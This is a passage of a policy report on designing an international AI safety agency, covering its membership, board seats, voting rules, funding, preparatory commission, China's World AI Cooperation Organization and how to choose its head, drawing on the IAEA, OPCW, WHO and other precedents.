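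A smaller group of states with frontier developers could go into more detail, and its members would host the developers to be inspected. But such a group cannot form while the United States refuses to join and China pursues its own organisation. The Call's signatories could form a smaller group, but most of the companies they worry about would be based outside its member states.

Earlier agreements do not clearly favour either a large or a small membership. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, examined five arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses. The Biological Weapons Convention is open to every state but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union breached it with a secret weapons programme that defectors later exposed. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a smaller group that coordinates export controls, decides by consensus, and Russia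 has been accused of using that rule to block updates to the control lists. The START treaties let their only two parties, the United States and Russia, inspect each other's nuclear forces. Russia halted the inspections in 2022 and later suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine.

The last of these cases suggests a risk for the Trump–Xi guardrails. If two rivals are the only members, a quarrel about something else can end the inspections. Having a third party present at the inspections would not prevent the quarrel, but other members would still have a reason to keep the agency running.

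Founders could open the agency to every state that accepts its duties and start it with however many join. They should avoid making its start depend on particular countries. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, including the United States and China, neither of which has. A treaty that took effect after, say, 30 ratifications from any states would not give particular countries the power to block it.

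### What an agency could do without either power

An agency without the United States or China as members could still test their models once those models were on sale in member countries or free to download. It could warn its members about what it found, collect their incident reports and train evaluators for governments that have none. Members could also require foreign developers to pass the agency's tests before selling to their citizens. If the European Union were a member, few companies would want to ignore that requirement.

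The members might also have some power over the supply of chips, because the Netherlands signed the Call and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones. However, the Dutch government has often coordinated its export controls with Washington and would probably be reluctant to use them against American companies. Belfield makes access to chips the main reward for accepting oversight. An agency without the United States could not offer that reward, because American companies design most of the chips.

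Some American developers might cooperate anyway, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did when they signed the Paris Declaration (or Paris Call). But voluntary cooperation can end at any time. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks a means of enforcement, and Libnanews found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement.

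Without the two powers, the agency's most serious gap would be models that a company uses only internally. It could not enter the laboratories where most such models are, and might learn of a model only after that model had caused harm. The agency would still be useful as a testing and warning service for its members, but it would fall far short of the IAEA-like body that Stubb would prefer. Its founders should state these limits plainly, or governments may wrongly assume that someone is watching those laboratories.

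### Who sits on the board

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 seats. The outgoing board fills 13 of them with states that are advanced in nuclear technology, though the IAEA's statute does not define how to measure "most advanced". In practice, the leading nuclear countries always keep their seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, with attention to regional balance.

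The chemical weapons organisation elects all 41 members of its Executive Council. Each region has a fixed number of seats and must give some of them to the states with the most significant chemical industries. A state with a large industry therefore competes with other states in its region for a seat rather than holding one by right.

For AI, the choice of measure would decide who gets the reserved seats. Counting companies that train frontier models would produce a very short list of countries. Counting computing power would add countries that host large data centres for foreign companies, such as the United Arab Emirates. Counting the chip supply chain would add the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would also raise the question of whether to give a seat to Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but does not belong to the UN. China would oppose this.

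A workable rule might reserve seats for states that host developers above the agency's reporting threshold, and fill the rest by regional election. The agency would update the list of these states every two years, because a country's position in AI can change much faster than its position in nuclear power. A state removed from the list could still stand for election.

### Votes, weights and vetoes

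Under the usual rule of one vote per member, a country of half a million people counts as much as one with a billion. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, weights votes mainly by each member's financial stake. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes. The most important decisions need 85 per cent, so the United States alone can block them.

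Weighted voting makes sense at the IMF because the members with the most votes also put up the most money. An AI agency has no equally obvious basis for weighting votes. If votes followed computing power, the United States would probably have more than half of them, and other members would have little say in the agency's decisions. If votes followed population, India and China would dominate.

A veto lets one state stop a decision however many others support it. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have one, which keeps them in a body that might otherwise act against them. It also protects them and their allies from scrutiny. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of an investigation into who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The following June, the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, where no state has a veto, voted by 82 to 24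 to let its staff identify the culprits. The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71 of 106.

The United States, Russia and China all belong to that organisation and to the IAEA, so great powers will sometimes accept inspection by a body where they have no veto. They may find this easier because neither body can impose penalties by itself. As Wasil and colleagues explain, the IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council, where decisions on sanctions are subject to the veto. An AI agency could likewise let no state veto its findings of fact and leave punishment to governments.

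The size of the required majority matters almost as much as a veto. If every member of a 35-seat board votes, a two-thirds rule requires 24 votes, so any 12 members can block a decision. Whether abstentions count also makes a large difference. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions and two members not voting. Such findings require a simple majority of the votes cast. The finding would also have passed under a rule of two-thirds of the votes cast, which would have required 15 votes. Under a rule of two-thirds of all 35 members, it would have failed by five votes.

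A double majority is a way to reassure countries that fear the rest will outvote them. A decision has to pass in two groups, here the AI-producing states and everyone else. The effect depends on how large the first group is:

| Rule on a board of 35, all voting | Fewest votes to pass | Fewest votes to block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 18 | 18 |
| Two-thirds | 24 | 12 |
| Majority of 13 producers and of 22 others | 19 (7 + 12) | 7 producers or 11 others |
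| Two-thirds of 13 producers and of 22 others | 24 (9 + 15) | 5 producers or 8 others |
| Majority of 2 producers and of 33 others | 19 (2 + 17) | 1 producer or 17 others |

With the IAEA's split of 13 producers and 22 other states, requiring two-thirds of each group still takes 24 votes in total. Under the ordinary rule, the 22 other states and two producers could overrule the remaining 11 producers. If each group must reach two-thirds, any five producers can block a plan. This also protects the other states, since any eight of them can block a plan that every producer wants.

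The last row shows the danger for AI. If the United States and China are the only producers, a majority of producers requires both, so each has a veto. Founders who want a double majority should define the first group to include at least three states, so that no single member can block a decision. In a group of three, two close allies could still block one together.

The board should not use the same voting rule for every decision. Suppose the agency's staff find that a model can attack electricity grids, and the developer's home country wants to delay the warning. Under an ordinary two-thirds rule, that country would need 11 allies on the board to block it, and a powerful country might well find them. The agency could instead convene its members unless the board votes to stop it. Similarly, when one member of the chemical weapons organisation demands an inspection of another, the inspection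 goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote against it within 12 hours.

Warnings and requests for information could follow that rule, and the board could adopt standards and budgets by a two-thirds vote. A double majority would then be needed only for intrusive steps, such as extending inspections to a new kind of facility. A developer's home country should be allowed to speak, but not vote, on decisions about that developer. It could still press other governments, but it would at least have to persuade them.

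### Companies, scientists and civil society

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) already treats companies as partners. It acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, and commits policymakers, researchers and developers to building a common evaluation framework. An agency could go further and give some companies seats on its board.

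Some international bodies already give seats on their boards to industry and other groups outside government. At the International Labour Organization, which sets standards for working conditions, governments have 28 of the 56 voting seats on the governing body, and employers and workers have 14 each. The board of Gavi, which funds immunisation in poorer countries, includes vaccine manufacturers alongside governments, UN agencies and a civil-society representative.

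Developers have a good case for taking part in the agency's decisions. They know their models better than any inspector does, and can say whether a proposed test would measure anything useful or take six months to run. Without them, governments may set rules that sound strict but fail to address the danger. Companies that help write a standard may also be more willing to follow it.

AI developers on the board would be helping to govern their own oversight. This is less of a problem for employers at the International Labour Organization, because they represent millions of firms and the workers' representatives have as many votes as they do. Frontier AI has perhaps ten leading developers. If they held a quarter of a 35-member board, about nine seats, they would need only three governments to reach the 12 votes that block a two-thirds decision. They could also learn about their rivals' test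 results, and might favour rules that only large companies can afford.

Scientists and civil-society groups raise different problems. Many AI researchers have worked for the leading developers or taken their money, and someone has to decide which civil-society groups speak for the public. An organisation with a vote would also share responsibility for the board's decisions. CeSIA might have found it harder to criticise the Paris text if it had helped to approve it.

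Scientists, companies and civil-society groups could advise the agency's board without having a vote. Wasil and colleagues conclude that rapid technical change calls for strong technical expertise within governing bodies. A scientific committee could provide this expertise, with the right to address the board and publish its advice. Companies could sit on a separate committee that comments publicly on draft tests before the board adopts them. A developer under investigation could respond to the findings but would leave before the board discussed them. Civil-society groups could attend open meetings and submit written questions to the board. Only governments would vote, and they would be held responsible if the agency failed.

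### Where the money comes from

Most international organisations rely on assessed contributions, which are membership dues set by a formula based on each country's ability to pay. Under the UN's formula for 2025 to 2027, the United States owes 22 per cent of the regular budget and China about 20 per cent. The IAEA uses an adapted version of the same scale, under which the United States owes about a quarter.

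The absence of both the United States and China would be more of a political problem than a financial one. Suppose an AI agency cost €400 million a year, roughly the size of the IAEA's regular budget, and divided the cost using the UN's scale. Germany's share of about 5.7 per cent would be €23 million. If every country except the United States and China joined, the members would have to cover the missing 42 per cent, and Germany would pay about €39 million, a large increase but still a small sum for a government. Each member of a 30-state coalition would pay even more for an agency of that size, but the coalition could reduce the bill by starting with a smaller agency, since staff pay would be the largest cost.

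Dues can be based on a country's share of the regulated industry instead of its national income. At the International Maritime Organization, which sets safety rules for shipping, dues depend largely on the size of each country's merchant fleet, so Panama and Liberia are among the largest contributors. An AI agency could charge more to states that host large data centres. This seems fair because those states would create most of the agency's work, but it would discourage them from joining.

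Voluntary gifts are easier to collect and let donors choose what they pay for. By the early 2020s, dues covered less than a fifth of the World Health Organization's (WHO) income, and donors had earmarked most of the rest. The Gates Foundation, which has no vote in the assembly, was among the three largest contributors. The members still approved the budget, but the donors decided which parts of it were funded. They gave generously to eradicate polio, while programmes on chronic diseases struggled for money.

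The World Health Organization's members agreed in 2022 to reduce its reliance on gifts by raising dues in stages to half of the base budget by 2030–31. In January 2025 the United States, the largest contributor, announced that it would leave. The WHO cut its proposed budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, even though the remaining members accepted another 20 per cent rise in their dues. An AI agency that depended on gifts could face the same pressure over a single test result. A donor could fund training courses instead of inspections, without needing to ask for a different result.

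Dues protect an agency less than they appear to, because a member can refuse to pay them. At the end of 2025, members owed the UN's regular budget a record of nearly $1.6 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and the United States owed most of it. Guterres warned in January 2026 of "imminent financial collapse". The UN's financial rules worsened the shortage by requiring it to credit members with unspent money, including money it had never received. UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, lost more than a fifth of its budget in 2011 when the United States stopped paying because the other members had admitted Palestine.

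Large contributors can also weaken an agency while paying in full, by holding down its budget. From the mid-1980s until 2003, the IAEA's main funders kept its regular budget at zero real growth, although the inspectors' workload was increasing. This limited the number of inspections without any government having to vote against one.

Industry fees would make the agency less dependent on governments, but it would then depend on the companies it was supposed to test. The World Intellectual Property Organization, which handles international patent and trademark applications, earns more than 90 per cent of its income from fees, but it has so many applicants that none matters much to its budget. If ten AI developers paid equal fees to cover an agency's whole budget, each would account for a tenth of it. With five developers, each would account for a fifth, close to the American share at the UN.

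Fees are safer if a company pays the same amount whatever the result and cannot choose its evaluator. National regulators could collect them as a condition of selling in member countries, so that companies from non-member states would pay too. The money should go into a common fund, so that no evaluation team's salaries depend on a particular developer.

With an endowment, the agency could live on the income from invested capital and avoid yearly bargaining over its budget. At a cautious 4 per cent a year, a budget of €400 million would need an endowment of €10 billion. Governments are unlikely to provide that much in advance, and the AI companies that might do so would become the agency's founding benefactors. Members would also lose the ability to withhold contributions, their usual means of correcting an agency that wasted money or exceeded its mandate. A small endowment for scientific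 work would avoid most of these difficulties.

Dues should therefore fund inspections and warnings, while fees fund routine evaluations and gifts fund training. A cap on each member's share would limit the damage if that member left, and the agency should be allowed to keep unspent money as a reserve. If the largest contributor paid a quarter of the budget and then stopped, a reserve of one year's spending would cover the gap for four years, giving the other members time to agree on new dues.

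## The preparatory period before the agency opens

After states have agreed on votes and dues, an agency still has no building, staff or bank account. A preparatory commission, a temporary committee of the states that signed the treaty, usually handles the preparations until the treaty takes effect and the first assembly meets. It works through a small provisional secretariat under an executive secretary. Many of its seemingly routine decisions constrain the agency's first head.

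### Decisions that the first head inherits

The IAEA's founders set up an 18-state commission in an annex to the Statute in October 1956. The commission hired a Swiss official, Paul Jolles, as executive secretary and prepared the first assembly's agenda and rules of procedure. It made recommendations on financing, the first year's budget, the permanent staff and the headquarters location. It also designated the states that would hold the reserved seats on the first Board of Governors. This gave it influence over the choice of the first head before the agency existed, because the board chose the head, subject to the General Conference's approval.

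The host city is probably the hardest choice to reverse, because an agency head who found it unsuitable could do little once the evaluators had moved there. The host country signs a headquarters agreement, which protects the agency's premises from search and its staff from prosecution over their official work, and also covers taxes and visas. Such agreements can fail, as in 1988, when the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and the UN General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. An AI agency would need a host that admits both American and Chinese evaluators, and whose courts cannot order the agency to hand over a developer's test results. It would also need secure computing facilities.

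Staff rules and the first budget also limit the head's choices. Suppose the commission budgets for 200 posts, and the provisional secretariat has already filled 120 of them on five-year contracts. The new head can fill only the remaining 80, and if the budget assigns 60 of those to training and conferences, only 20 are left for testing models. The governments that had just approved this split would have to vote again to change it.

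Confidentiality rules determine what the head may say in an emergency. The preparatory commission for the chemical weapons organisation drafted a confidentiality policy in advance, and the members adopted it at their first conference in May 1997. An AI agency would need similar rules to protect model weights and trade secrets. But if those rules required a developer's consent to disclose a test result, the head could not warn members about a model that can attack electricity grids, even with a clear power to convene them. The AI agency's preparatory commission should therefore draft an exception for warnings along with the rules.

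Provisional officials often stay on. Jolles became a deputy director general of the IAEA, and Brock Chisholm, who ran the World Health Organization's interim commission, became its first Director-General. Continuity helps a new agency start work quickly, but an executive secretary who wants the top job has a reason to please the governments that will fill it. The shortlist for head also depends on earlier bargains. Governments tend to trade senior posts against the choice of host city, so a country that wins the headquarters may find it hard to claim the top job as well.

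The founders can limit these lasting effects of early choices, which researchers call imprinting, without leaving everything undecided. They could end all provisional contracts a year after the head takes office and leave a quarter of the posts unassigned in the first budget. They could also choose a head-designate about six months before opening, while the drafts can still change, because a head who arrives after the commission has finished will have less chance to influence the early choices.

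### How long earlier bodies took

Founding times vary enormously:

| Body | Starting point | At work | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Statute opened for signature, October 1956 | Statute in force, July 1957 | 9 months |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Convention opened for signature, January 1993 | Convention in force, April 1997 | 4 years 3 months |
| Nuclear test-ban organisation | Treaty opened for signature, September 1996 | Treaty not in force; commission at work since November 1996 | 30 years so far |
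| International Energy Agency | Washington conference, February 1974 | Agency founded, November 1974 | 9 months |
| Financial Action Task Force | G7 summit, July 1989 | First standards published, April 1990 | 9 months |

The table makes the treaty bodies seem quicker to set up than they were, because their times leave out the negotiations. Those took about three years for the IAEA and more than a decade for the chemical weapons ban. The times for the International Energy Agency and the Financial Action Task Force cover almost the whole process of setting them up.

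A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, uses these two bodies to argue that governments can move quickly in a crisis if they start with what a new body has to do. Oil-importing countries created the International Energy Agency after the 1973 oil embargo. They placed it inside the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which already had offices and a payroll. They also agreed to apply its treaty provisionally, so members began to carry out their duties before their parliaments had ratified it. Even in this period, members had to hold emergency oil stocks and share oil in a severe shortage. The treaty formally took effect in January 1976, 14 months after the agency opened.

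But the International Energy Agency's 16 founding members had a common interest and did not need the consent of the oil exporters. An AI agency that wanted to inspect American and Chinese developers would need the consent of the United States and China, the countries most likely to object. The energy agency's quick start also had a drawback, because only OECD countries can become full members, which still excludes China, the world's largest oil importer.

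The same article in IPS Journal raises the difficulty of who would represent each state. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, brings together officials with roughly the same responsibilities. Few countries have an AI ministry, and the ministries that exist cannot investigate or punish companies. A preparatory commission for AI would probably consist of diplomats, trade officials and a few evaluators, who could spend months learning to understand one another. Governments could shorten this by sending the head of their AI safety institute, if they have one, along with a diplomat authorized to negotiate.

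The two arms-control bodies in the table differed mainly in their treaties' rules for entry into force. The chemical weapons convention needed 65 ratifications from any states and would take effect 180 days after the last of them. Hungary supplied the 65th in October 1996, and the United States ratified four days before the convention took effect. American supporters had warned that the country would have no seat on the first Executive Council if it missed that date. The deadline put pressure on a hesitant United States, whereas the test-ban treaty lets any of its 44 named states delay its entry into force by not ratifying.

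Both commissions did useful work before their treaties took effect. The chemical weapons commission trained inspectors, who began work within weeks of the convention's entry into force, although it left the members a long list of unresolved issues. The test-ban commission has built about 300 of a planned 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, and its network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. Its signatories pay assessed contributions even though the treaty is not in force. But the commission cannot demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect, and an interim AI body would probably face the same limit.

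### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile been founding its own AI organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it on 26 July 2025 and suggested Shanghai for its headquarters, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). That November, Xi Jinping presented it to Asia-Pacific leaders as a way to cooperate on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. On 16 July 2026, less than a year after Li's speech, 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai.

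The full list of signatories in 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no member of the G7 or the European Union. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November China counted 38 founding members. Kenya and South Africa signed both this agreement and the Call (cash.ch lists them among the Call's supporters), so governments evidently don't see the two projects as alternatives.

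The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its work will be mostly promotional. State television, cited in Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), listed three areas: helping developing countries build AI capacity, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's role in AI governance. Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* also lists more consistent technical standards, systems that work together and support for open-source software. The organisation deals only with civilian AI, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*.

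None of these accounts mentions inspections, tests of frontier models or emergency meetings. State television even said that joining would not unnecessarily constrain any country's AI development. This probably helps explain the speed, because governments can agree quickly to an organisation that requires little of them.

The agreement needed further legal steps after signature. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first country to ratify and was still working to get the organisation running, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The Russian government then accepted the agreement and instructed its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, as Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации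 сотрудничества по ИИ* reported on 18 November.

It is less clear whether the treaty is in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as the effective date of both the agreement and the Russian government's resolution. The date seems more likely to be the resolution's, since less than three weeks earlier China had described the organisation as still being set up.

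Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement, according to Klerk.ru, which state television said covers the organisation's organs, decision-making and membership. The official and press summaries do not explain how members will choose the head, how long the head will serve or how many ratifications the treaty needs. They name no head or provisional secretariat and give no budget or opening date. Russia says it will help improve the organisation's working mechanisms, according to Rambler's *Россия присоединилась к созданию новой мировой организации по искусственному интеллекту*, so some of these details may still be open to negotiation.

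China has a strong position in these preparations. It proposed the organisation, will host it and was the first to ratify the treaty. It is also the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and records who has joined. If China also supplies most of the early staff and money, the first head, whatever their nationality, will inherit an office that already works closely with the Chinese government. A host in Europe or North America could gain the same influence over an AI safety agency.

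### When international officials help to design the agency

Officials of existing international organisations usually help governments design new ones. In *Organizational Progeny* (2014), the political scientist Tana Johnson examined a sample of nearly 200 intergovernmental organisations and found that such officials had taken part in designing roughly two-thirds of them. Where they had played a larger part, states tended to have weaker means of controlling the new body, such as vetoes, financial control and frequent oversight. Johnson also used case studies to trace how officials had influenced the design.

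Johnson argues that the officials want new organisations to be insulated from governments, and have the expertise and time to design them that way. A diplomat may attend one meeting a month, while a secretariat writes the background papers, suggests the options and keeps the draft between meetings. Guterres said that only member states could create an AI agency, which is legally correct, but his staff could still write much of the first draft.

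The comparison does not prove that involving officials makes a new body more independent. Governments may invite officials to help mainly when keeping control matters less to them, in which case the body would have been fairly independent anyway. The case studies make a causal effect more plausible, but governments are likely to watch the design of an AI inspectorate more closely than that of a development programme.

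The choice of drafting secretariat therefore matters for an AI agency. IAEA officials would bring experience of inspections, and OECD officials would bring experience of assessing national policies. Either group might also copy procedures from their own organisation that suit AI badly. A mixed team that included evaluators from several AI safety institutes would reduce this risk. Official accounts of WAICO mention UN officials mainly as guests and speakers. If these officials had no larger part in the drafting, Johnson's finding would suggest that states control the organisation rather tightly.

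A drafting team that is independent of governments may still depend on companies. If it lacks technical knowledge, it may borrow staff from the leading developers, which would create the same conflict of interest as giving those developers seats on the board.

### Starting before the treaty

The preparatory period adds to the delay that Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch objected to. If an AI agency took as long to open after signature as the chemical weapons organisation did, a treaty signed at the end of 2027 would take effect in early 2032.

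Agencies have often been able to act before their treaties were in force, contrary to the assumption behind his objection. The World Health Organization's interim commission helped Egypt obtain vaccine during the 1947 cholera epidemic, before the organisation's constitution took effect. An AI agency could similarly begin as a small unit inside an existing organisation and receive its treaty later.

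In its first year, a unit of perhaps 40 people could begin the work that needs no right of entry, such as comparing national institutes' test methods and testing models already on sale. Once governments had signed a treaty, a preparatory commission would take over the unit and start training inspectors and running practice inspections with volunteer companies. Compulsory inspections would begin only when the treaty took effect.

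Such a unit could also test the drafts. The IPS Journal article recommends an independent technical body like the one that serves the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention. Country assessments under that convention need consensus minus one, so the assessed country cannot block the result alone. The unit could try that rule on voluntary reviews of national AI regulators before anyone writes it into a treaty.

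If the OECD hosted the preparatory unit, work could start quickly, but China is not a member, and the founders might repeat the mistake of the International Energy Agency, which still limits full membership to OECD countries. A unit in the UN Secretariat would include everyone but would depend on an organisation that is short of money. It might be better for the OECD or a national institute to provide only offices and payroll, while a separate committee, open to any state, directs the work. The agreement with the host should let the unit leave with its staff, data and equipment.

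Spielkamp would still have a point, because a hosted unit cannot fine a company or stop it from training a model. The European Union and the United States would have to enforce their own laws in the meantime, as he recommends. Governments might also treat the unit as proof that they had acted, and lose interest in the treaty.

### Do provisional bodies stall?

Past cases suggest that provisional bodies usually survive, although their treaties sometimes fail. The commissions for the IAEA, the World Health Organization and the chemical weapons organisation each handed over to the planned organisation within about four years. The provisional civil aviation organisation opened in 1945 and handed over to ICAO in 1947.

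Other interim bodies lasted much longer. The preparatory commission for the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the deep ocean floor, worked from 1983 to 1994, and industrial countries accepted the result only after negotiators rewrote the mining rules. In 1948 governments set up an interim commission for an International Trade Organization, but the US Congress never approved the organisation's charter. The commission's small staff instead served the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a provisional arrangement, until the World Trade Organization opened in 1995. The Financial Action Task Force began as a temporary group, renewed its mandate several times and made it open-ended in 2019 without a treaty.

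These cases suggest that a stalled treaty need not stop useful work. The General Agreement's members cut tariffs for decades, and the test-ban commission still monitors for nuclear explosions. But neither the trade staff nor the test-ban commission gained the full powers that the founders had planned. Lacking those powers is less of a problem for a body that sets standards than for one that needs to enter laboratories. We can't tell from these cases how often provisional bodies fail, because they are well known and bodies that quietly closed are easier to overlook.

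The founders of the international civil aviation organisation limited its provisional predecessor to three years, which made it harder for governments to treat the provisional body as a substitute for the permanent one. An interim AI unit could have a similar limit, renewable by majority vote so that no single state could close it. When they vote, members should also have to state which treaty powers they still want and who is blocking those powers. The executive secretary's term should end on the same date as the unit's, so that the secretary has no reason to prefer that the treaty is never concluded.

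## Choosing, protecting and removing the head

An interim unit can manage with an executive secretary whom a few governments agree on privately. A permanent agency needs a written procedure, because its head will choose the inspectors, sign the findings about companies and decide when to raise an alarm. Governments that cannot dictate the findings may still try to influence them by controlling who holds the post.

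The Call does not mention the head. Wasil and colleagues describe how the IAEA picks its Director General, but none of their five main lessons for AI concerns choosing or removing a head. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice of the next UN Secretary-General is critical for AI governance, partly because the winner will have to build on the work of the UN's scientific panel. However, the Secretary-General does not inspect companies. Founders who model the agency on an existing body would probably also copy its rule for the head, so the details of those rules matter.

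### Five ways to choose a head

Under Article VII of the IAEA's Statute, the Board of Governors appoints the Director General for four years, with the approval of the General Conference. A candidate needs two-thirds of the board votes cast. In 2009 most industrialised countries backed Yukiya Amano of Japan, while many developing countries backed Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa, and neither reached two-thirds in March. Amano won in July by 23 votes to 11, which was enough only because one member abstained. If all 35 had voted, he would have needed 24. The rule favours a candidate who has the trust of the states with advanced nuclear industries, which hold many of the seats, and can also win votes from other states.

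States nominate candidates for UN Secretary-General, and each candidate submits a vision statement and discloses how they are paying for their campaign. After public question sessions, Security Council members "encourage" or "discourage" each candidate in secret straw polls. To win, a candidate needs nine votes and no veto. Much of the rest of the process follows custom. According to The National's *US envoy says next UN Secretary General should be chosen on merit* (2026), the council has no legal duty to rotate the post between regions, to prefer a woman or to exclude nationals of its five permanent members.

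The 2026 contest for UN secretary-general shows how the veto works. According to Arab News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*, two possible vetoes held up the front-runner, Rebeca Grynspan, while Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had only one permanent member against her in the tenth poll but was one vote short of the nine she needed. Rafael Grossi, whose inspectors report on states' nuclear programmes, had three permanent members against him. Their reasons are secret, but a veto is a serious obstacle for anyone whose job has involved antagonising great powers. The General Assembly has sometimes found a way round a deadlock. In 1950, after the Soviet Union refused Trygve Lie a second term, it extended his first by three years.

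The World Health Organization gives the final choice to all its members. Its Executive Board cuts the field to at most five candidates, interviews them and nominates up to three, and the World Health Assembly then votes by secret ballot. In 2017, the first time the assembly had a choice of nominees, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus of Ethiopia beat David Nabarro of Britain by 133 votes to 50 in the third round. This method favours an experienced politician who can campaign in nearly 200 capitals and count on a regional bloc. The secret ballot lets a small state vote against a powerful one's candidate without fear of punishment, but it also prevents anyone from checking whether governments voted as they promised. Candidates to lead an AI agency might compete by promising access to models and computing power, which would be awkward if the mandate left those to a separate fund.

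The World Trade Organization (WTO) chooses its head by consensus, so one member can block a candidate with broad support. Three senior ambassadors ask each delegation in private which candidates it prefers, drop the weakest in stages, and put forward the person most likely to be acceptable to everyone. In October 2020 they named Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala of Nigeria. She had broad support, but the United States preferred Yoo Myung-hee of South Korea and blocked the appointment. The WTO's procedures allow a vote as a last resort, but the members did not hold one. The previous head had left at the end of August, and the members could not agree on an acting head either, so four deputies ran the organisation for six months. Yoo withdrew in February 2021, the Biden administration dropped the American objection, and Okonjo-Iweala took office in March.

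At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, the council appoints the Director-General after a search. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires two-thirds of all member states to vote in favour, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. Each state has one vote but sends two delegates, one for the government and one for national scientific interests, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. The method favours a respected physicist who can run a large laboratory. It probably works well partly because CERN does not inspect its members, so they have little to fear from a strong head.

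### Three candidates under three rules

Suppose an AI agency's 35-seat board votes separately on three candidates. The first is a scientist who once led tests that delayed an American company's new model. The second is a diplomat who has chaired climate talks and never taken a position on AI. The third is an executive who left a leading developer three years ago.

The veto rule here requires 21 out of 35 votes, the same share as at the UN, and gives the United States and China a veto each. Consensus means general support without a vote and no objection from any member, as in the CERN council's rules (CERN, 2023). The United States opposes the scientist, and neither power opposes the other two.

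| Candidate | For | Against | Abstaining | Veto rule | Two-thirds of votes cast | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 27 | 4 | 4 | Fails | Passes (needs 21) | Fails |
| Diplomat | 23 | 0 | 12 | Passes | Passes (needs 16) | Passes |
| Executive | 22 | 12 | 1 | Passes | Fails (needs 23) | Fails |

The scientist has the most supporters but fails two of the three rules. The executive passes the veto rule although a third of the board is opposed, because none of the opponents has a veto. The diplomat passes all three rules and has no opponents, but lacks the support of 12 members. Under CERN's stricter rule of two-thirds of all members, the diplomat would fall one vote short of the required 24 and only the scientist would pass.

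Governments would vote differently under different rules. They would abstain less if abstentions counted against a candidate, and a state with a veto might drop its objection in return for a deputy's post. But an agency that has to report unwelcome test results needs a head whom most members actively want, and CERN's majority is the best way to check for that support. The United States and China could still join without a veto, as they have at the IAEA. If nobody reaches 24 votes within, say, 60 days, the board should appoint an acting head by simple majority. CERN's convention requires its council to name an acting head whenever it postpones the appointment. A similar rule would have kept the WTO from going six months without a leader.

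### Scientist, diplomat, regulator or executive

A scientist, meaning someone who made their name in AI research or in testing models, can tell whether a company's explanation for a bad result makes sense, and good evaluators would probably like to work for one. But many leading AI scientists have taken strong public positions on how dangerous the technology is, and a government that disagreed would treat their warnings as proof of bias. Knowledge of the field also goes out of date quickly, and few researchers have managed several hundred people or defended a budget before an assembly.

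Much of the head's work will be persuading states to ratify the treaty, pay their dues and let inspectors in. A career diplomat has experience negotiating for a government and knows how to keep rivals talking to each other. But diplomats are also trained to find wording that everyone can accept. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is a question of fact, and a head who softened the answer to keep a government in the agency would defeat the agency's purpose.

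A regulator has run a national authority that licenses or inspects an industry such as aviation, medicines or nuclear power. They have already ruled against powerful companies and know how to collect evidence that will survive an appeal. But national regulators can usually rely on a court to enforce their orders, and an international agency can't. A regulator from an older industry may also expect standards to last for decades.

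A former executive of a company that develops AI knows better than any outsider how a developer decides to release a model, which internal tests it runs and what it would prefer not to show an inspector. This knowledge would be especially useful for models that a company uses only internally. But people would suspect bias in any lenient finding about the executive's old employer or any harsh finding about a rival. Companies might also hesitate to give trade secrets to someone who used to compete with them.

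A regulator seems the best choice to head an agency with inspectors, with a scientist as deputy. A diplomat might be better for a body that only set voluntary standards. But founders shouldn't expect too much from a head's professional background. José Bustani, whom members removed as head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 2002, was a career diplomat. So was his successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, according to the Acronym Institute.

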